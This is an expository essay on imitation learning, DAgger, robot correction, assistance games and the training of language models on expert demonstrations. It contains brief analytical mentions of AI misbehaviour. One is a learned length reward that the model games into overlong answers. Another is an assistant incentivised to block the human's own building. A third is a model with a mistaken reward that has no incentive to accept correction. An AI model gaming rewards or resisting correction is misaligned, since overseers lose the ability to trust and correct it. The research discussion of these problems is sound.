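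Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, bound how much worse a program can do than the expert it imitates. Let ε be the share of the expert's situations in which the program chooses a different action, and let T be the number of steps in a run. If the penalty for each step is at most 1, the program's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

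With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100, which covers every step. A program that is right 99 per cent of the time can reach this bound. It takes one wrong action per 100-step run on average, and if that mistake always comes at the first step and the program never recovers, all 100 steps go wrong.

Most programs will do better than that. Suppose there is a one per cent chance of a mistake at each step, and a mistake still makes every later step wrong. In a run of 100 steps, about 37 go wrong on average. In a run of 200, about 114 do, roughly three times as many. The number of wrong steps grows faster than the length of the run because a longer run has more chances for a mistake and more steps after it.

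More recordings of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart by copying a person's driving. The track floats in space, so a kart can fall off the edge. The program kept falling off however many laps it had to copy, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover. The surgical residents' videos of flawless operations didn't show this either.

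### Labelling the learner's own situations

Ross and colleagues' solution is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which has the expert say what to do in the situations that the learner itself reaches. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a policy to copy the recorded actions.
2. The program runs this policy and records the situations it gets into, including the bad ones.
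3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The program adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and at the end the program keeps the policy that does best in a test.

If the kart drifts towards the edge, the next set of examples includes the expert's label for that situation, which is to steer back. The kart may still fall off on that run, but the label affects what later policies do in the same place.

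The bound for DAgger depends on how easily the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert controls everything afterwards. Suppose the learner controls the first few steps of a run and the expert controls the rest. Giving the learner one more step changes the total cost only if it chooses a different action from the expert, and then it adds at most u. Giving the learner all T steps adds at most u × T × ε. After enough rounds, DAgger's extra cost is at most this amount plus a constant that does not grow with T.

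The table shows the main part of each bound for an error rate of 0.01.

| Steps in the run | Copying | DAgger, u = 1 | DAgger, u = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 5 |

The comparison is slightly too favorable to DAgger. The error rate for copying covers only the situations the expert meets, while the rate for DAgger covers the more varied situations the learner meets, so 0.01 may be harder for DAgger to achieve. If a mistake is irreversible, like a bad cut in a tailor's cloth, u can be as large as the number of steps left, and DAgger's advantage disappears.

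In Super Tux Kart, each round was one lap, or about 1,000 situations. After 5 rounds the DAgger policy almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. The expert supplied a steering value for every situation, five for each second of driving, which comes to about 1,000 corrections in a little over three minutes. A master tailor in Monrovia could not have given an apprentice that many corrections on a pair of trousers, and few apprentices would have tolerated so many.

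The researchers also tested DAgger on the game Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a program that could see the game's internal state and calculate the consequences of each move. The expert always jumped over obstacles from well back, so a policy that merely copied it had no example of how to get free when pressed against an obstacle, and often got stuck there. DAgger's policies reached such spots too, but the expert then labelled them with the moves it would make, and later policies learned to get free. The best policy covered an average of 3,030 units of a stage that was about 4,250 long.

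Copying does much less harm when an action has little effect on what comes next. In a third test, programs read handwritten words one letter at a time, using each guess to help identify the next letter. A copying program got 83.6 per cent of letters right, and DAgger got 85.5 per cent. A wrong guess can cause an error on the next letter, but the program still has that letter's image to work from.

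### Espresso, laundry and boxes

The robotics company Physical Intelligence combined correction with practice in a more recent system. The system, described in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), takes camera images and a written instruction such as "make me an espresso" and controls a pair of robot arms. The company first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then on demonstrations of the task it was to perform.

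The robot then attempted the task, sometimes alone and sometimes while an operator watched and took over by remote control when it made a mistake. People judged whether each attempt had succeeded. From these judgements, a second program learned to use the camera images to estimate how many steps remained until success. Actions that improved the estimate enough got the label "positive", and the rest got "negative". The robot's program trained on both kinds of labelled action, and afterwards always received the instruction to act in the positive way.

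Training can treat the actions in a failed attempt differently, which lets the program learn from the attempt without copying it. For example, a robot that drops the coffee filter may have ground the beans well beforehand.

In the box assembly task, the robot worked in a real factory, where it folded a flat sheet of cardboard, stuck on a label and put the box in a crate. In each of two rounds, it made 600 attempts on its own and 360 with operator interventions. Successes per hour fell after the first round, but after the second they were twice what they had been with demonstrations alone. The table gives the results for this and other tasks.

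| Task | Time limit | Result after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Double espresso | 200 seconds | More than twice as many successes per hour, about half as many failures |
| Varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | More than twice as many successes per hour, about half as many failures |
| Cardboard box | 600 seconds | Twice as many successes per hour |
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 50% more successes per hour, without operator corrections |
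| One T-shirt, collar facing up | 200 seconds | 97% success, without operator corrections |

The company ran these tests itself, but the robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight, and the factory used its boxes for real packaging. This work was done for customers, unlike the lane changes in the 2004 simulator.

It is hard to say how much the corrections contributed, because the box attempts always included both corrected and unassisted runs, and on the last two tasks in the table the robot improved a good deal without an operator taking over. Amin and colleagues write that an intervention disrupts the robot's work, that even expert operators vary in quality, and that corrections do little for subtle matters such as overall speed. In their view, corrections mainly help the robot get past large mistakes and show it solutions it would not have found by itself.

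The robot also needed people in the last two tasks. Someone decided whether each shirt was properly folded and set up the next attempt, but no expert showed the robot what to do differently.

*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the same method to humanoid robots in shops. An operator steps in only when the robot behaves erratically or is about to fail.

### How a takeover differs from a workshop correction

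Human teachers sometimes correct novices in much the same way. A senior surgeon taps a screen and takes the controls from a resident, and an experienced quartermaster can take over from a novice on watch. The robot may learn more from the interruption than the resident does, because the operator's movements are added directly to its training data, while the resident sees only the instruments move.

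An operator's takeover shows the program which action to take but not why. If the operator turns a box round before folding it, the cardboard may have been bent, or the label may have been about to end up on the wrong side. The program has to learn from further examples when to do the same. Judgements of success also leave out the reason. Amin and colleagues collected 1,200 attempts to teach the robot to fold one T-shirt with its collar up. A person who could already fold shirts would have needed only a sentence of instruction, and if they also knew that the shirts were for a shop display, where customers look at the collars, they could have worked out what to do with a polo shirt.

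The comparison is not entirely fair, because the robot also had to learn the movements, and the researchers did not test whether a more detailed written instruction would have worked. People can also correct an apprentice without giving reasons, but a tailor's apprentice could ask somebody why, or find out months later when learning the next stage of the work.

A workshop correction can also affect the learner's standing. An apprentice who keeps spoiling cloth may have to wait longer before cutting any, and one who seldom makes mistakes gets more interesting work. DAgger optionally lets the expert control part of each run and gradually withdraw, which looks like a master's growing trust. In one of the Mario tests, the expert's share halved every round. But the researchers had fixed this schedule in advance, so the expert would have withdrawn at the same rate however badly the learner performed.

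Engineers decide whether a robot is reliable enough to work unsupervised, and may then give it harder tasks. They are judging a piece of equipment, though, and the robot can go on learning whatever anyone thinks of it. It cannot become an operator who corrects others unless somebody builds a system for that purpose. An operator who rescues a box is not defending a standard of conduct, so how a group uses sanctions to uphold its norms is a separate matter.

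The robot also cannot dispute a correction. In π∗0.6, the second program estimates whether the robot's own actions bring the task closer to success. It could do the same for the operator's actions, but Amin and colleagues labelled every correction "positive" in training, whatever the estimate. They say this is reasonable if human experts always give good corrections, though they also report that the quality varies. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* uses the same rule. If an operator interrupts a good fold and replaces it with a clumsy one, the program still learns the clumsy one as an example of what to do.

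A human apprentice might object in that situation. If a tailor tells an apprentice to let down a pair of trousers, the apprentice may reply that the customer asked for them short, and the apprentice may be right. Walsh and colleagues' learner comes a little closer to this, because the score it reports affects whether the teacher steps in. But it can only report a number, and the teacher cannot learn from that number that the demonstration was mistaken.

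This probably does little harm with boxes, because the operator is usually right and anyone can check whether the box holds together. It would matter more in a task where the expert's objection is the only evidence of a mistake, since nothing in the training data would then show that the expert was wrong.

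## Experts who teach and machines that assist them

A person who knows that a robot is learning from them can choose what to show it. Someone making coffee might open the cupboard where they keep the spare coffee, even though the tin on the counter is still full. This slows them down but helps the robot learn where to find more coffee. Inverse reinforcement learning ordinarily assumes that the expert is only trying to do the task well, so it cannot account for their opening the cupboard.

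In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell proposed a different arrangement, in which a person and a robot work together towards a goal that only the person knows at first. Abbeel and Russell had helped develop the earlier methods.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in those methods. The first is that the robot adopts the human's reward function as its own. A robot could correctly infer from a person's morning behaviour that the person wants coffee, but the robot should not want coffee for itself. They instead give the robot a single permanent objective, to maximise the person's reward, and let it learn what that reward is.

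How much difference this makes depends on how someone writes the reward function. A robot that adopts the function may keep the coffee if a full cup earns points whoever has it, and will bring the coffee to its owner if only the owner's full cup earns points. But a robot that tries to maximise the person's reward also treats what it has inferred about that reward as an estimate, so it has a reason to reconsider when the owner pours the coffee away.

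The other fault is that an efficient expert may be a poor teacher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a person explaining the steps, showing the robot the spare coffee and telling it what to do if the pot stays on the heating plate too long. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making coffee with some guidance, even if its first attempts are undrinkable. This is much closer to workshop learning than the two-minute highway recordings were.

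### One reward for two players

The game has two players, a human and a robot. It begins with a reward function drawn from a set of possible ones. The symbol θ stands for whatever distinguishes that function from the others, such as how much the human prefers coffee to tea. The human knows θ, while the robot knows only how likely each value is.

At each step, both players see the situation, choose an action and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the situation and aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions. The reward has no term for teaching or learning, but a robot that knows θ will earn more for both players, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

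Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of policies depends only on the current situation and the robot's belief about θ (the probability it gives to each value). This makes the game far easier to solve than most games in which players have private information, though it can still be very hard. The result assumes that the two players can agree on a joint plan before they start, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is unrealistic.

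"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" treats apprenticeship learning as a two-phase game between a human and a robot. The robot learns from the human in the first phase and acts alone in the second. If the human behaves as though no robot were there, the robot's best policy is to use inverse reinforcement learning and then maximise expected reward. But behaving that way is not always best for the human.

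In their example, the human and the robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples.

| The human makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
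| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

An expert working alone would make two staples. From this, the robot would learn only that the expert prefers staples, so it would make nothing else. By making one of each, the expert gives up 0.02 immediately and gains 4.10 later.

The lower row is worth 51 whatever θ is, while the upper row is worth 92 × (1 − θ), so making one of each is better than making two staples when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By the same reasoning, it is better than making two paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.55. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

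Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then compared the two kinds of demonstrator on a grid where some places were worth more than others. In the first phase, a simulated human steered the robot from the middle of the grid. In the second, the robot started from a random position and acted on the reward function it had inferred. The rewards depended on 3 or 10 features, and the researchers tried 500 random sets of weights for them.

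The expert demonstrator maximised its own reward. The instructive one also tried to make the features along its path resemble the averages the robot would expect from someone with those preferences. In one example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The instructive demonstrator visited both good areas.

The robot did better after the instructive demonstrations on all three measures: how much reward it lost by not knowing the true weights, how closely its inferred rewards matched the true ones, and how closely the behaviour those rewards implied matched the behaviour implied by the true ones. The differences were highly consistent (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for each), and the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10.

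It also helped if the robot assumed the human would make some mistakes. A robot that assumes the human acts randomly learns nothing from a demonstration. But if it assumes the human never makes mistakes, many different preferences predict the same path, and the human can't show it which one is right.

Both demonstrators in this experiment were programs, not people, and the instructive one knew which algorithm the robot was using. The results show that teaching can help such a robot, but they don't show that people teach this way.

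### What people change when they teach

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether people perform a task differently when they are teaching it than when they are simply doing it. Their theory is that a good teacher picks the examples most likely to lead a learner to the right conclusion. The numbers 2, 2 and 2 are all even, for instance, but 2, 18 and 202 are much better for explaining what "even" means.

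In their first experiment, 59 people recruited online moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the others earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, one route made it clearer early on where the person was heading. People showing a partner took the clearer route in 1.82 out of 3 attempts on average, compared with 1.05 for those only doing the task. They did this even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway.

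The second experiment involved 58 people and a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or took away two points per step, which made eight possible combinations. All participants knew which colours were safe and earned points for their own moves. Those in the showing group also expected to earn the points a learner scored on a different grid after watching them.

People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it walked over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and looped back and forth between safe colours. Those showing the task revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those only doing it. Despite these detours, the two groups scored about the same on their own grids.

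Ho and colleagues then gave the recordings to an existing inverse reinforcement learning program, which assumed that everyone was just doing the task. It still inferred the rewards more accurately from people who were showing how to do the task than from those who were only doing it. A robot can therefore benefit from teaching without being able to recognise it.

Human learners benefited too. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, showed 464 demonstrations from the tile task to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been showing the task. Someone who would otherwise be right 70 per cent of the time would be right about 78 per cent of the time.

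The researchers also told some observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. This multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by only 1.14, but it raised observers' confidence about as much as the better demonstrations did.

These were small puzzles with strangers, but the results fit the stone-tool experiment at St Andrews, where being shown also worked better than only watching. *Show or Tell?* found that, in a cooperative teaching game, demonstrations worked better than language when the teacher and learner perceived different things, but were less likely to convey nuanced information.

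### When a robot mistakes doing for teaching

If people teach, a robot could learn more by assuming that they do. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, examine what happens when this assumption is wrong. Their example is a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and has to find out whether it may also walk on the grass.

Suppose the robot starts out thinking that grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and then sees a person walk on the pavement. If grass is allowed, someone who is not teaching is equally likely to use either surface, so a robot that assumes the person is not teaching lowers the probability that grass is allowed from a half to a third. But a teacher would always walk on the grass if it was allowed, to show that it was. A robot that assumes the person is teaching therefore becomes certain that grass is forbidden, which is unjustified if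 the person was just walking home.

Milli and Dragan prove that the opposite mistake is never worse. They call someone who simply performs the task a literal human, and a robot that expects this a literal robot. A pedagogic human teaches, and a pedagogic robot expects teaching. The proof compares four pairs, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. A pedagogic human with a pedagogic robot.
2. A pedagogic human with a literal robot.
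3. A literal human with a literal robot.
4. A literal human with a pedagogic robot.

The first pair does at least as well as the second because the pedagogic robot's policy is the best response to a pedagogic human. The second does at least as well as the third because the pedagogic human has adapted to the literal robot. The third does at least as well as the fourth because the literal robot's policy is the best response to a literal human.

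They then tested both robots on Ho and colleagues' recordings from the tile task. The theory predicted that the pedagogic robot would do better than the literal one with people who had been asked to teach, but it did slightly worse, by a margin that was not statistically significant. People's teaching varied more than the model allowed. Only 70.0 per cent of those in the teaching group fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one.

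This variation cannot fully explain the result. When Milli and Dragan simulated it, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90 per cent, which was still higher than the literal robot's. People must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers did not identify.

A better model of people might not help either. Milli and Dragan construct a case in which the model that predicts behaviour more accurately is worse for inferring the reward behind it. Their case depends on the robot starting with the wrong idea of how common each reward is, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. They suggest it may be more useful to build simple robots that people find easy to teach.

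### An assistant that builds houses

Researchers now usually call these games assistance games. Early examples had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The human sees a transparent blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to help build the house without seeing the blueprint. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both players a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

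An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method hardly helped. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues' program instead learns to predict which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. It then searches through possible sequences of moves, much as a chess program does.

The program practised with a simulated human, whose behaviour greatly affected the results. Simulated people who always tried to maximise their reward finished at least 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42 per cent. Assistants trained with these unrealistically good builders performed worst. The researchers got better results by combining planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions by five people.

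In simulation, a human working alone needed about 245 building actions. With the AssistanceZero assistant, the human needed 179, and the assistant built about a quarter of the house. With a second assistant, which learned by imitating an experienced player in the assistant's role, the human still needed 241.

Sixteen people then built a house with each assistant, with an expert human helper, and alone, in random order. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone.

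The assistant's responses to corrections impressed participants. In one case, it built the walls too high, and when the human removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. The operators in Physical Intelligence's factory could show a robot what to do at a particular moment. This assistant could also infer what a correction implied for the rest of the wall, because it was estimating the whole design and had practised on many similar houses.

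The comparison put imitation at a disadvantage, because only nine of the recorded sessions included a human assistant to copy. Building from a blueprint also suits an assistance game unusually well, because the human knows exactly what the finished house should look like and the goal never changes. Someone asking for help with an essay may not know what they want until they have read a draft.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the approach to language models, the programs behind chatbots, by treating each message as a move. An assistant that is uncertain about the user's goal would then have a reason to ask questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the game this way and deliberately gives the assistant an imperfect model of the user. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) sets up a similar problem that rewards the assistant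 for how well it does the task and penalizes long messages and extra turns.

Conversation does not always help, however. In *MT-PingEval*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) gave the two language models in each pair different information and a fixed amount of text to exchange. The pairs often did no better by talking back and forth than when one model summarised its information and the other acted immediately.

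The mathematics is also still difficult. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives exact solutions for games in which a single step can settle the robot's uncertainty, but notes that full planning is still too slow to run while a robot is working. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers efficient methods for a version in which the two players meet repeatedly, and these methods approach at least 63 per cent of the best achievable reward. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held belief in computer science is false.

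### Wanting coffee or fetching it

A tailor's apprentice is meant to learn to care about straight seams, and to sew them even for a customer who would never notice. An assisting machine might sew the same seams, but only because it has inferred that its user wants them straight, and it should sew crooked ones if the user turns out to prefer those.

A machine that serves people's aims in this way has the advantage of treating a correction as evidence about what it is trying to achieve. A machine that has adopted a mistaken reward function has no incentive to accept correction, because its behavior already scores well under that function. The advantage is limited, though. In the two-phase game, the robot gets no more evidence once it starts working alone, and if it has ruled out the true reward from the beginning, no amount of evidence will help.

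Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compare the machine with an employee. Employers have to design incentives because employees have desires of their own. With a machine, they argue, the conflict arises only because it lacks information about what people want. That is true of the robot in their game, which by definition has the same reward as the human. Engineers would still have to make sure a real machine shared the human's objective.

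Laidlaw and colleagues ran into this problem on a small scale. To make learning easier, they tried rewarding an assistant only for its own building actions, and it built slightly more. But they warn that this reward could give an assistant an incentive to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself, even though the human just needs a finished house.

Coffee is an especially favourable example for the view that a robot should serve people's wants rather than share them, because people want coffee for themselves, but they want others to share some of their other values. Someone who thinks it wrong to scald a visitor would presumably want the robot to avoid scalding visitors too, whoever it works for. A perfect assistant to Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" driver would help to hit other cars, while a chauffeur with ordinary standards of driving would refuse.

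But a machine can adopt bad standards as easily as good ones. Lave points out that apprentices in an exploitative trade also learn the exploitation. A machine that held firmly to bad standards would be hard for its users to correct. A reasonable compromise is a machine that serves its user within limits it will not cross for anyone. Somebody has to decide on those limits, and they cannot come from a game with one human.

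### People outside the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that a robot might serve a group of people with competing objectives, but leave this for later work. Adding more people would give the visitor and the other drivers some weight, but it would not necessarily let the robot question anyone's aims. In the two-player game, the robot can be unsure what the human wants, but it has no basis for thinking the human should want something else.

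Some standards also aren't the wishes of any player in the game. Suppose a street of tailors has a rule against calling over a customer who is talking to the tailor next door, and one tailor's assistant has the chance to do it. The tailor would make a sale and the customer might get better trousers, so calling out is the best move if only their rewards count. It may still be the best move if the neighbour's loss counts too, provided the trousers are good enough. But it would break the street's rule, which doesn't depend on who would gain from a particular sale.

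If the tailor's reward function includes respect for the rule, the assistant could infer this from his behaviour as long as he follows the rule. If he breaks it once, the assistant may infer that he cares less about the rule than his earlier behaviour suggested, while the other tailors would think he had done something wrong.

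## Language models trained on experts' demonstrations

The assistants in these games learn from one person at a time, whereas a language model first learns from the writing of many people, most of whom never meant to teach a machine. It then learns from good answers that companies pay a far smaller group to write. These answers are demonstrations in the same sense as two minutes of recorded driving.

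### Copying an expert's words

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the model's probabilities are its policy.

In the first stage, pretraining, engineers train the model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample requests, and training makes those answers more probable. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose an expert wrote "Press it flat" and the model assigns the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The answer then has a probability of 0.09. If training raises the probability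 of "it" to 0.6, the answer's probability rises to 0.27.

Training a language model on experts' demonstrations is behavioural cloning, as *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) both point out. The model always continues from the expert's words during training but from its own when it later writes alone, so it can drift much as the copied kart driver did.

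### Forty contractors in 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the people who wrote demonstrations for InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning its model GPT-3. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They chose applicants who flagged sensitive text and ranked answers much as the researchers did, and who wrote careful replies to sensitive requests. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 per cent each, followed by American at 17 per cent.

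The demonstrations covered about 13,000 requests. Customers submitted about 1,400 of these, and the rest came from material the contractors wrote. Most demonstrations were short. The average answer was 38 tokens for a contractor's request and 88 for a customer's.

OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced training data. It reversed these priorities for the final evaluation because truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". Ouyang and colleagues explain that training the model to refuse some requests would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later. The resulting model, InstructGPT, followed most instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

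A program that tried to infer the contractors' values from these demonstrations would instead have inferred a temporary priority of their employer. The driver who acted "nasty" for Abbeel and Ng was also following a script, but here the script applied to the whole training set.

The contractors had more contact with their learner than that driver did. They could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, and they also ranked four to nine of the model's own answers to each request. The researchers trained a second program to predict these rankings and used its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning.

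But the contractors could not see where a customer would use an answer, and they agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues therefore write that they aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and themselves, rather than to "human values" in general.

### Professionals paid by the hour

AI companies now also hire people for their professional knowledge. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor, a start-up that supplies such workers, hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025 and has had OpenAI and Anthropic as clients. A dermatologist could earn up to $250 an hour and a poet up to $150. The work includes demonstrations, but much of it is criticising what models write.

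凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a Chinese article from 2026, describes a contractor it calls Katya, who had lost work in content marketing to automation. She joined several hundred people who invented questions that users might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then listed in detail what made the answer ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

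Nobody told Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for. Her managers referred only to "the client". They paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. In her next job she rated conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She could read the chatbot's replies, but she could not tell whether they had anything to do with the answers she had written earlier.

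The list of criteria adds information because a demonstration alone leaves out the reasons behind it. Katya could specify that an answer should mention a deadline or avoid a certain tone, but she did not know how the client would use the answers, so her lists could not account for that.

Working conditions also affect what experts demonstrate. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications specialist describes learning the job without human guidance. Her client then sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. An answer written under those rules shows what a professional can do in the time allowed, which may not be what she considers good work. Mercor's spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some contractors using AI to criticise AI, so the label "human expert" is not always accurate.

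These articles follow a few people who were willing to talk, and other projects may tell their workers more. Still, a master tailor can look at the apprentice's next pair of trousers and adjust his demonstration. Katya could not do this, and the contractors of 2022 could do it only partly.

### What an inferred reward adds

Cloning trains a model only on text that experts wrote. Inverse reinforcement learning also trains the model on answers it generates, using the inferred reward to score them. This gives the model practice in continuing its own text, and engineers can use the same reward to choose among several candidate answers.

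Wulfmeier and colleagues found that inverse reinforcement learning gave small improvements over behavioural cloning in summarising, translation and school mathematics, and a clearer gain in the variety of answers. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the method to the steps of an expert's reasoning as well as the final answer. Interest has grown quickly, and a survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, appeared in 2025.

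Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, describe a method called PARED that closely resembles Abbeel and Ng's. It works as follows:

1. The researchers choose the features. They used eight: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, five measures of topic, and length.
2. The model answers the same requests as the experts.
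3. The program fits a classifier, a formula that estimates from the features how likely it is that an expert wrote a given answer. The formula has a weight for each feature, each feature's square and each product of two features.
4. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of that estimate. An answer with an 80 per cent estimate gets −0.22, and one with a 10 per cent estimate gets −2.30.
5. The model writes new answers, and reinforcement learning shifts it towards those with higher rewards. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from the model it started as.
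6. The program refits the classifier, adding the model's recent answers to the earlier ones, and training continues from step 5.

The main test used a small model with about three billion parameters and 4,000 demonstrations, half for adult users and half for children. The researchers compared each trained model with the original on 800 new requests. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer, excluding ties.

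| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Cloning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

Adding PARED to cloning raised the win rate by 6.8 percentage points with the larger set of demonstrations. PARED alone did worse than cloning on that set but better with few demonstrations. In one conversation, a user whom the model was supposed to treat as a child asked how to use a pipe, and then an animal, as a weapon. The original model went back to suggesting ways to use the pipe. The cloned model declined and recommended talking to a trusted adult. With PARED added, it also suggested physical activity and writing things down.

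The "expert" that wrote these demonstrations was GPT-5.1, a larger language model, although the title mentions imitating humans. The judge was also a language model, and Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may reflect its bias toward certain styles or lengths.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes a rival method, supported by some evidence from human experts, that replaces the list of features with a critic. The critic is the same language model as the learner, used in a second role. It compares an expert's answer with the learner's and must identify the expert's or declare a tie. The critic is rewarded when it is right, and the learner is rewarded when the critic is wrong.

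In the largest poetry test, the trained model's poem beat the human expert's in 25.0 per cent of comparisons, and a cloned model's poem did so in 5.9 per cent. The judge was again a language model, GPT-5. Another test used a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and a program can check the answer. The method solved 54.4 per cent of these puzzles, compared with 40.7 per cent for cloning.

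### Better scores or a captured value

None of these results shows that an inferred reward captures something the experts value. What the studies measure is whether answers score better.

In one failed version of PARED, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once and did not update it afterwards. It gave longer answers a higher reward, and the model's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the experts' averaged 532. By the end, the classifier usually rated the model's answers as more expert-like than the experts' own. The classifier rewarded length itself, whereas the experts may have written at length to explain things properly.

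Refitting the classifier largely fixed this problem, and answers stayed near 648 tokens. But the refitted weights, like those in the 2004 algorithm, reflect the learner's current faults, and they become less informative as the learner grows more like the experts.

Some evidence suggests that the weights contain useful information about the demonstrations. When the researchers rewarded the cloned model simply for high helpfulness and harmlessness scores, its win rate was 73.8 per cent, well below PARED's. With a model from another family, however, the simple reward produced a win rate of 75.9 per cent, compared with 61.8 per cent for PARED.

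Wulfmeier and colleagues had no true reward to compare the learned reward with, so they measured how closely it followed the usual test scores. For summaries, its correlation with a measure of word overlap with a reference summary was 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. For mathematics, its correlation with correct answers was only 0.17. The corresponding figures for a reward taken from a cloned model were close to zero. The learned reward is an improvement, but word overlap is a crude measure of what people want from a summary.

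As with driving, many rewards fit the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this limit to a theorem economists proved in 2002. If a whole answer counts as one action, giving every answer to a question the same bonus does not change which answers are best. Demonstrations of good medical advice and good limericks therefore cannot show whether the expert thinks the advice matters more. *IR³* (2026), which infers rewards from how training has changed a model's answers, likewise does not claim to recover the exact reward used in that training.

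Copying an expert and inferring the expert's reward are less distinct for text than for driving. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) argues that, under standard assumptions, supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, so researchers can calculate a reward from the probabilities of a model trained only to imitate. If so, extracting a reward from a model is not evidence that it has learned a value rather than a habit of writing.

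### Reading other people's corrections

A language model arguably differs from the 2004 driving program because, before any contractor wrote a demonstration, it had trained on a vast amount of text in which people correct and criticise one another and explain things. This text contains far more correction than any apprentice in Monrovia overheard. On a sewing forum, for example, someone posts a photograph of a puckered seam, several people say what went wrong, and the poster argues back or tries again. Editors mark up drafts, and judges explain why a lower court was mistaken.

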